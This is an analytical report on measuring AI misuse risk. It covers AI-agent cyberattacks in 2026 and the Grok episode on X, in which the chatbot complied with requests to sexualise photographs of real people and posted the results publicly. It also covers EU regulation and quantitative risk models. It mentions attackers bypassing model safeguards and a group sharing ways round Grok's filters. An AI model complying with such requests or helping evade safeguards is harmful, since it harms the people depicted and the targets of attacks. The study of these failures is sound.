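OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 concluded that offenders were mostly using AI to carry out familiar schemes faster. That is compatible with Anthropic's cases, because help that only saves time for one person can give another a new ability. Ransomware is decades old, but the person selling it apparently couldn't produce it before. A state-backed group probably had skilled hackers already, so it mainly gained labour.

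Security companies can see attacks that a model's developer can't, including those that use open-weight models. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked an agent to find a way in, without explaining how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. CrowdStrike's Eric Loui said that older open models such as DeepSeek's worked well enough for many attackers, who could easily overcome the models' safeguards.

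Neither developers' records nor security companies' records give a representative sample of misuse. A developer sees only its own users, catches only some offenders and chooses which cases to publish. Unusual cases are also more likely to get attention. A security company mostly sees attacks on organisations that can afford to hire it.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software that directs an AI agent through an attack. The software was designed for professionals who test their clients' defences. Johnson reports that attackers combined it with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. These resellers let attackers avoid vetting, because the developer never deals directly with the actual user.

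The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC added that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. This fits the NCSC's forecast in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals. But an assessor should also ask what the tools let people do who lack a typical attacker's skills. The techniques in the Argentine case were old, but someone who had never learned them could have given the same instructions.

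The authorities were most worried about ARTEX, a free tool for testing defences. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that it came out in July and that the FBI dated its criminal use to at least August. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, and 90% of them first appeared after the removal. Taking down the original copy didn't stop people from getting the tool, though some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

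On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against governments, police forces and other critical services around the world since at least October. It did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The headline of Constantin (2026) gives the bureau's description of the change: *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. According to ThreatRoundup, people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, and the FBI did not say how many incidents there had been.

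Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it. Reports of unauthorised access stayed below 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). There were 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from under 7 in spring to 10 in September and 52 in October.

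### Why the counts are hard to interpret

One attack can lead to many breach reports, because when someone breaks into a company that handles data for others, all of its customers may have a breach to report. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes one attack in November that affected about 2,200 companies. If a single attack can produce that many reports, Japan's October figure could have risen sharply without a similar rise in attacks.

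The same article cites a private survey that found 237 breaches in all of November, far fewer than were reported to the Commission in half of October. The survey and the Commission may define a case differently, so the gap doesn't mean that attacks fell. Within the survey, breaches at companies providing online services to other businesses rose from fewer than 10 a month until the summer to 52 in November. This is better evidence that attackers had turned to such companies, because the figures come from the same source.

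The Commission's figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so they understate the total. The widely reported figure of 260 million people affected since April is too high because it counts many people more than once.

AI's role in the Japanese breaches is uncertain. *Double Trouble* says only that many are thought to have involved AI. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests that AI has removed a language barrier that used to protect Japanese companies. In Solaiman and colleagues' terms, this would be a gain in utility for foreign attackers. The explanation is plausible for scams that depend on natural-sounding Japanese, but it explains less about attacks on software flaws, which work much the same in any language.

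Japan counted breaches without establishing how many involved AI, while the British and American agencies identified AI's role but gave no comparable totals for the rise. Investigators could close much of this gap by checking a random sample of breaches each month for signs of AI agents and publishing the share that show them. The FBI has already listed technical traces that ARTEX leaves.

Better detection can also make crime appear to rise. If there are 1,000 AI-assisted attacks a month and investigators recognise 10% of them, they record 100. If a new list of technical traces helps them recognise 20%, they record 200, even though the number of attacks is the same. Attackers can also lower the figures. Analysts told Johnson that some attackers now write new malware for each target, which makes it harder to link attacks to a known group.

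Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks wouldn't measure uplift, because some of the attackers would have succeeded without AI. A trial can estimate how many by using a control group, but nobody can observe the same period without agents. Records of real attacks, unlike trials, show what people with real motives do to organisations that are trying to stop them. These records are strong evidence that criminals now use agents successfully, but they don't reliably show how much harm the agents have added.

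### Timing

The trial results and the attacks came in roughly the order one would expect if agents mattered. RAND's chatbot trial ended in January 2026 and found little clear uplift. By April, its researchers had found that an agent could complete the same challenges with hardly any guidance. ARTEX appeared in July, criminals were using it by August, and the NCSC dates the rise in Britain to September.

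The order of these events doesn't establish that agents caused the rise. AI also helped defenders find and publish many more flaws in 2026, which gave attackers more to exploit even without their own agents. Publicity about AI attacks may also have led companies to look harder for breaches. The evidence also reached officials slowly. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws, and the NCSC didn't announce its "marked rise" until three weeks later.

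Open-weight models are another possible explanation for the increase in attacks. With a lag of four to seven months, they would have matched the closed models of April 2026 between August and November, when the attacks increased. But Loui's account suggests that many attackers succeeded with older models. If so, the software that turned those models into agents may have mattered more than any improvement in the models, and restricting Mythos Preview could have done little to prevent these attacks. The restriction was better suited to guarding against the discovery of flaws that nobody yet knew how to fix.

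## A case: image editing on Grok

Records of cyberattacks rarely show how much AI contributed. There is a clearer record of how people used xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X, because Grok published its output where researchers could count it. In December 2025 and January 2026, users had Grok turn photographs of real people, mostly women, into sexualised images. X changed the product several times within three weeks, so researchers can compare what people did before and after each change.

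### Three weeks on X

Grok has an account on X. When users mentioned it under someone else's photograph and asked for an altered version, it posted the result as a public reply. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that requests to undress people grew throughout December.

X then added a button that let users edit images without permission from whoever had posted them. *When Grok Becomes A Liability* dates the button to 25 December, while Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature to 29 December.

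On 31 December Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. It posted over 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. Both figures come from a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

X limited the Grok account's image-making to paying users on 8 January (9 January in some reports). About a week later, it said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction applied to Grok's separate app and website.

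### How many images, and of whom

Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images posted over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

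The standard error of the 65% figure is:

√[(0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 20,000] ≈ 0.0034, or 0.34 percentage points

The 95% range is therefore only about 30,000 images on either side of 3 million. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images, and its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's estimate depends far more on how it classified the images than on sampling error. It counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it used an AI model to sort the sample. Red Hot Cyber reports that this model scored 95% on a measure that combines missed images and false alarms, and that people checked every image of a child. The CCDH and Times totals are also closer than they look, because The Times counted only women and CCDH's figure for women was just under 2 million.

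CCDH did not assess whether the people depicted had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out, and some users will have asked for pictures of themselves. *Grok Unleashed*, an earlier report for AI Forensics by Bouchaud (2026), provides indirect evidence. Among 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 95% were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post. But this covers every use of Grok, including ordinary questions, so it doesn't show how many image requests were about other people.

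Bouchaud also examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. About 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Only 6% of all the images showed public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

### What each change did

In Davis and Chouinard's terms, the changes worked in different ways:

| Change | Effect, and for whom | Condition that shifted |
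|---|---|---|
| Editing button, late December | Encouraged X users who already wanted to alter a photograph; may have "requested" that others try | Perception and dexterity |
| Musk's post, 31 December | Changed no feature | Perception, and legitimacy among users |
| Limit to paying users, 8 January | Refused free users an image from the account; left subscribers free to continue | Ability to pay, which is not one of the three conditions |
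| Block on revealing clothing, mid-January | Refused most requests for bikinis, even from subscribers; still allowed leotards and one-piece swimsuits | Legitimacy, since X now publicly disapproved |
| No change to the app and website | Continued to allow sexual images in private | None |

The decision to limit image generation to paying users shows why an assessor has to specify which product they are assessing. The limit blocked free users on Grok's X account, but they could still make images through Grok's website or app, so across all of Grok's products it only discouraged them. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics called the change insulting and ineffective.

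The feature also affected the people in the photographs, who weren't the ones using it. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, someone whose picture drew these requests was notified of each response, so every image could also be an act of harassment.

### What was new

Nudification apps, which make clothed people in photographs look naked, existed long before image editing on Grok. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a 2019 app with more than 95,000 active users and a group of 34 services that drew over 24 million visitors in September 2023. People with some technical knowledge could also make such images with open-weight models on their own computers.

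| | Open-weight model | Nudification site | Grok on X in early January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Set up and learn the software | Find a site and upload a photograph | Reply to a post |
| Cost | A suitable computer | Often free at first, then from about $0.06 an image | Free until 8 January |
| Audience | Nobody, unless the user shares the image | Nobody, unless the user shares the image | The public, often including the person depicted |
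| Apparent legitimacy | Support from other members of specialist forums | A business built around the abuse | A standard feature of a major platform, used publicly by its owner |

The price comes from Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), *From Celebrities to Anyone*. According to Koever (2026), *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, users need only an email address to get their first few images free. Since the older services were already cheap and easy to use, Grok's audience and apparent legitimacy probably mattered more than the small saving in effort. Grok also reached people who would never have looked for a nudification site.

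The Times compared Grok's output with MrDeepFakes, a large forum that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. This comparison may exaggerate Grok's lead, because the forum's figure covers only videos that people chose to publish there, while Grok published everything it made on X. Nobody has a comparable count of what nudification sites produce in private. Those sites have millions of visitors a month and could have made millions of images too, so Grok may not have been the largest source overall, even though the scale of its public output was extraordinary.

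### Did the product changes cause the rise and fall?

A better model from xAI could instead explain the surge. Neither the Times nor AI Forensics reports a new one, but xAI did not answer the Times's questions and could have updated its model without saying so. The share of sexualised images suggests that Grok's behaviour changed little. That share was already about half in Bouchaud's sample, most of which predates January, and the Times's conservative figure for early January was 41%. People made far more requests but seem to have asked for much the same kind of image. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different definitions and Bouchaud's sample includes the first two days of the surge.

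If half the images in the nine days before Musk's post were also sexualised, Grok had already published about 150,000 sexualised images, and anyone monitoring the account would have had a clear warning.

It is harder to say what started the surge, because the button, Musk's post, the news coverage and the New Year holiday all came within days of each other. The button appeared at least two days before the surge, so it was probably not enough by itself. An experiment that gave the button to a random half of users could have separated its effect from that of the publicity.

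The Times reports that limiting the feature to paying users greatly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly subscribers, accounted for 22% of images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had continued at the same rate, output would have fallen from about 490,000 images a day to 108,000, still three times the level before the surge. Some of the actual fall may have been due to people losing interest.

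By 13–14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10%. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had added safeguards. That is the likelier explanation for such a large drop, especially since the Times found soon afterwards that Grok was largely ignoring requests for bikinis. But the users had also changed, and the share could have fallen without any safeguard if subscribers wanted different pictures from everyone else. AI Forensics could test this by comparing verified users' images before and after the limit.

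Some users may have moved elsewhere. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, but its brief doesn't explain how it chose the conversations. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual AI images and videos from the forum 4chan between 27 January and 8 March, and found that most of the videos and a large share of the images came from open-weight models. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they can't show whether Grok's former users had moved to 4chan.

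They also found that 55.8% of the material depicted people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. They see this as a shift towards ordinary victims, which fits Bouchaud's finding about Grok. But some of the earlier research covered MrDeepFakes, which allowed only material depicting celebrities, so part of the difference comes from where researchers looked.

xAI's own records could show how many people switched to the app or website. Outsiders have had trouble getting even public data. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into the wider problem of such images on the platform. But even if every user had switched, the images would no longer have appeared automatically beneath the victims' own posts. The restrictions could therefore have reduced public harassment without reducing the number of images people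 made.

### Would a firm refusal have been enough?

There is a good argument that focusing on buttons and audiences misses the obvious failure, which is that the model did not refuse. AI Forensics notes that Grok complied with simple, direct requests, so users did not have to get round any safeguard. If it had firmly refused them, the button and Musk's post would have done little harm. A tester could have found the problem before launch by sending the model a few hundred such requests, without needing a human trial or a theory of affordances.

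Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model can't determine whether someone consented is a weak defence here. A model could follow a rule against making any real person in a photograph more exposed, whether or not that person consented. The rule would stop some people from editing pictures of themselves, but that is a minor drawback, and X adopted a similar rule in January.

But the refusal has to be reliable. *When Grok Becomes A Liability* cites a Reuters count of 102 attempts in ten minutes, of which Grok complied fully with about 21 and partly with seven. A chatbot that doesn't comply with nearly three-quarters of requests can still produce an enormous number of images if enough people ask. Ding and colleagues also cite reporting that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to put women into bikinis, so other companies' safeguards were imperfect too.

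Firm refusals would probably have prevented most of the Grok episode, but they would do much less about open-weight models, whose users can remove the refusals, or about sites built to make such images. Refusal is also separate from capability. Many image models could make these pictures, so testing capability alone would not have singled out Grok. Testing what Grok refused would have revealed the danger, and knowing that it would publish the results to a huge audience would have shown how urgent the danger was.

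### The EU ban

Governments reacted quickly. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and Britain's communications regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general opened their own within two weeks. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. AI Forensics pointed out that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, applied to X but not to Grok's website and app, where users could make more explicit images. Months later, IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* that Grok.com was still hosting such images, which disappeared after journalists asked about them.

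*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the EU's AI Act in July 2026, and the ban took effect on 2 December. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. Under the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the law if making such material is the system's purpose. A provider also breaks it if safeguards are inadequate and the system's design, capabilities or "user-facing functionalities" make such material a foreseeable and reproducible outcome without major technical changes.

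The second condition allows a ban based on what a product makes easy, which goes well beyond testing the model. But its wording may not cover many of Grok's bikini pictures, because they show no intimate parts. It may also not cover an open-weight model that needs substantial modification before it can make images that do.

The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small companies. A small company's site with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000. The lower limit matters because *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites.

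Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the day the ban began. The researchers tested all ten with an AI-generated picture of a woman. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) reports that eight removed clothing and six undressed her completely without payment. The only safeguard was a box users ticked to confirm that they had consent. In Davis and Chouinard's terms, the box is barely a request, since a dishonest user can get past it with one click.

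The first day is too early to judge the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the sites had over 38 million visits in October, including more than 6 million from the EU, which provides a baseline for judging the ban later. It also reports that the European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools.

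### Mapping the whole system

Those requests reflect a broader approach that some governance researchers recommend, which is to start from the harm, map every technical and organisational part that contributes to it, and only then decide who should change what. For example, the makers of a training dataset can remove abusive images once, and the removal covers every model trained on that version. Groups that work with victims may be better able than developers to judge which images are abusive.

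Ding and colleagues have drawn such a map for sexual deepfakes. It covers 11 kinds of technology that help people create the images, distribute them, find the tools, keep the services running or collect payment. For Grok, the map includes the model, the chatbot, X, the app stores, the payment system and a Telegram group for getting around Grok's safeguards. The researchers compared their map with 63 US state laws and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies or developers. Most of the others punish individuals.

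The map also identifies companies that could act when a site's owners won't. One audit found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of 85 nudification sites, and MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew. But a map doesn't show how much each part contributes, or whether users would quickly find a replacement. Ding and colleagues call for research on these knock-on effects.

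Regulators hardly needed a map to decide whom to approach first about Grok, because xAI owned the model, the chatbot and the social network. A map is much more useful for a nudification site, which may depend on one company for its model, another for hosting and a third for payments.

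## From uplift to risk: baselines, forecasts and risk models

A trial might show that AI doubles the share of novices who succeed at a harmful task, but it can't show how many more crimes or deaths will follow. To estimate that, an assessor has to choose what to compare the AI with and then find numbers that no trial provides, such as how many people would attempt the harm and how much damage each success would do.

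### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a procedure for estimating marginal risk. They designed it for open-weight models, but most of it works for any system. One of their two worked examples is sexual images that people make from photographs without consent:

1. *Identify the threat*, including who would carry it out and how. Here, individuals and online groups alter photographs of people they know or of public figures.
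2. *Describe the existing risk.* People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of a Telegram bot based on older techniques had made more than 100,000.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Social networks can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removals across several platforms.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Users can train an open-weight model to depict a particular person. Once somebody shares the trained model, non-experts find it much easier to use than Photoshop.
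5. *Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.* Many image models run on a laptop or phone, so nobody can realistically keep them out of circulation. Platforms can still act against models tailored to this purpose, and against the images.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Even if future models have good safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones they already have.

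Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk of this kind. In their other example, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too.

The sixth step is the most useful to reread now. The judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Both assumptions look weaker now that an open-weight model has turned Firefox's fixes into attacks before the fixes reached users. An assessor who had recorded only the 2024 conclusion would not have known when to revisit it.

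When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, they found that six of the studies were incomplete. None of those six could show by itself that open models had added risk, though that doesn't make them wrong. The procedure doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### How a moving baseline hides growing risk

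The fourth step requires a baseline to compare the model with, and companies disagree about which to use. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. They also point to a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art.

In transport, this comparison keeps risk from rising or reduces it. AI companies that compare each model with the last one often apply a weaker test: whether the increase in risk is small enough to accept. Suppose a company accepts any model that adds less than 25% to its predecessor's risk, and every new model adds 20%. Every model passes, but after ten releases the risk is 6.2 times its starting level (1.2 to the tenth power). If the company had applied the same limit to a fixed starting point, the second release would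 have failed, because the risk was already 44% higher.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem as a choice between two baselines. A "pre-AI" baseline includes only older technology, such as what people had in 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers are inconsistent in their safety policies about which one they mean.

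Comparisons with competitors add another difficulty. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would do this only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase, and that it would announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

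One reasonable argument for this is that if anyone can already get the same help elsewhere, expensive safeguards may inconvenience honest users without stopping any criminals. But Williams and colleagues point out that a company rarely knows exactly what a competitor's model can do or how well its safeguards work. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a model with a million users sometimes gives dangerous health advice, and the developer of a model with a hundred million users drops its safeguards to match, far more people will get bad advice. One careless developer could also lead several others to relax their safeguards at once. Williams and colleagues note that the same reasoning would sound odd in aviation, where an airline could not persuade a regulator to lower its standards because a rival had more passenger deaths.

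The argument is strongest when the competitor's model is open-weight, because nobody can withdraw it. If the model is hosted, the competitor might fix its weak safeguards next month, and a company that had copied them would then have the weaker safeguards.

The simplest solution is a fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biology threshold. Since a model can exceed such a baseline without adding any risk, companies could report two figures for each model: the total increase in risk since a fixed date and the increase the model adds to what is already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) adds that thresholds should include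 a margin of safety, which makes sense when the estimates are this uncertain.

### A formula for expected harm

The estimate based on affordance theory counted offenders in a single population. To get from there to harm, an assessor divides the population into groups with different skills and includes the damage:

expected harm = the sum, over all groups, of (people × share who attempt × chance of success × damage per success)

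In an invented example, a country has 10,000 amateur painters and 100 trained picture restorers, and each year 1% of each group tries to sell a forged old painting. Amateurs succeed in 0.1% of attempts and restorers in 10%. Then a chatbot that advises on pigments, canvases and paperwork makes amateurs four times as likely to succeed and restorers 1.5 times as likely.

| | Attempts a year | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI |
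|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Restorers | 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Total | 101 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The average time between successful forgeries in the country falls from five years to a little under two. If each forgery costs its buyer $10,000, the expected harm rises from $2,000 a year to $5,500.

Changing one number at a time shows what the result depends on:

| Change | Expected successes with AI |
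|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Amateurs' uplift is twofold instead of fourfold | 0.35 |
| Restorers get no uplift | 0.50 |
| Twice as many restorers attempt a forgery | 0.70 |
| Twice as many amateurs attempt a forgery | 0.95 |

The amateurs matter most in this example because it assumes that every forgery does the same damage. Suppose an amateur's forgery sells for $5,000 and a restorer's for $50,000. AI then adds $1,500 a year through the amateurs and $2,500 through the restorers, although the restorers' uplift is much smaller. An assessor who worries about the most destructive crimes therefore needs trials with experts, which are much rarer than trials with novices.

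AI can also change how many people try. If the chatbot makes forgery look easy and the share of amateurs who attempt it triples, they will succeed 1.2 times a year on average instead of 0.4. An uplift trial can't detect this, because the researchers ask everyone to attempt the task.

The share of people who attempt a crime is usually the hardest number to find, especially for rare and terrible crimes. If only 0.01% of each group attempts a forgery, AI still multiplies the number of successes by 2.75, but the expected number is now about one success every 180 years. An assessor can therefore be fairly sure of the multiple but have almost no idea of the total, and a decision about release needs both.

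### What forecasters expected from novices in a laboratory

When there are no data, assessors ask people to forecast. Parry, Williams and colleagues report an unusually good test of such forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial before anyone outside the trial knew it. They were 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

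| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI made no clear difference to the success rate, though the typical forecaster had expected AI to more than double it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people who find a task routine forget how hard it was to learn. But 17 virologists are too few to show whether experts generally forecast worse, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

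The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The estimate covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved much closer together, but this is weak evidence that they had become more accurate, because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

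Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The Institute describes this as roughly a doubling.

The formula suggests that making novices five times as successful would not make the total risk five times as high, because the danger from trained people and from accidents in professional laboratories would stay the same. If novices account for a third of the original risk, the total would rise to about 2.3 times the original (two thirds, plus five times one third), which is what the forecasters expected. The same share roughly fits their answer when they assumed that 50% of participants succeeded instead of 5%. The median rose to 1.3%, or 4.3 times the original, and the formula gives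 four. Nobody asked the forecasters for this share, and medians from many people needn't follow a single model. Still, the calculation is a helpful check, because anyone who thinks that novices contribute far less than a third of the risk should expect a much smaller effect.

The forecasters expected about 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one. These figures look low given evidence that newer models avoid several of the mistakes that held back the 2025 participants. The forecasters may have overcorrected after their earlier forecasts proved much too high.

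### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

Cybercrime is easier to model than biological attacks, because it happens all the time and victims lose money that somebody can count. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed attempt. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, which multiplies four numbers:

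annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine scenarios, from phishing emails sent by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. For each scenario, they used police and industry data and case studies to estimate the four numbers for a world in which attackers had no useful AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each of these baselines.

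To estimate the chance of success, they divided an attack into steps such as getting in, moving through the network and stealing data, then multiplied the chances for each step, assuming that the previous one had worked. Multiplying makes small disagreements grow quickly. For an attack with ten steps, an expert who gives each step an 80% chance would put the chance of overall success at 11%, while an expert who gives each step 70% would put it under 3%.

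They then linked the four numbers to two tests of the model alone: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. For a particular task, experts estimated how likely a criminal group with full access to the AI would be to succeed at a given step if that task were the hardest the AI could do. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. A computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

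Collecting estimates from experts is slow. A model of ransomware attacks on small businesses needed 50 estimates from each expert, and nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached agreed to take part. SaferAI therefore used human experts for that scenario only. For the other eight scenarios, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts.

With the best AI of autumn 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both tests. Those higher estimates are probably closer to today's situation, given how far AI's hacking ability has advanced since autumn 2025.

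In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated losses fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrower ranges these experts gave, which left out the rare but enormous losses that had raised the average in the original baselines.

The simulated experts were also much more conservative about ransomware than the human experts. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large using the human experts' figures. The human experts also had lapses. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower than it,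 and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They published them so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree. This is a good reason, because a predicted tenfold increase in losses can be checked against the next year's figures, while a claim that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware is hard to prove wrong.

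The models leave out new defences and assume that attackers get past all safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets full access. This factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, because criminals without AI would carry on as before. If losses are $100 million without AI and $300 million when every attacker has it, they would be about $200 million when half of attackers have it. Applying the factor to the full $300 million would give $150 million, which is too low.

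The link between test scores and real attacks is the weakest part of the method, because it rests entirely on expert judgement, which can be badly wrong. In the laboratory forecasts, virologists who knew the tasks well overestimated the AI group's success almost eightfold. A good agent can also get far more out of the same model than a poor one, so an expert's estimate for a given score is incomplete without a description of the agent. A few uplift trials could correct the estimates wherever the two overlap, and RAND's novices would be an obvious place to start. The trials would still be useful for this even though, as SaferAI points out, they are expensive, cover only today's systems and can't include real state hackers.

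### A method from nuclear power

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to work out, for example, which sequences of failures could damage a nuclear reactor's core. In the AI version, assessors go systematically through a system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances (here, what is available to the AI itself), trace how each could lead to harm, and record their evidence and assumptions.

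Wisakanto and colleagues don't ask for precise probabilities. Assessors choose bands that each cover a wide range, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100". According to Murray and colleagues' summary, the likelihood of a harmful scenario comes from three parts:

chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it × chance that harm follows

Probability bands avoid the false precision of a figure like 0.37%, but they don't remove the uncertainty. In a hypothetical case, the capability almost certainly exists, and the chance of misuse and the chance of harm if misuse occurs are each between 1% and 10%. The overall risk is then between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. If a company would release the model at the lower figure and withhold it at the higher one, the assessment doesn't settle the decision, but it does identify the two probabilities the company needs to investigate.

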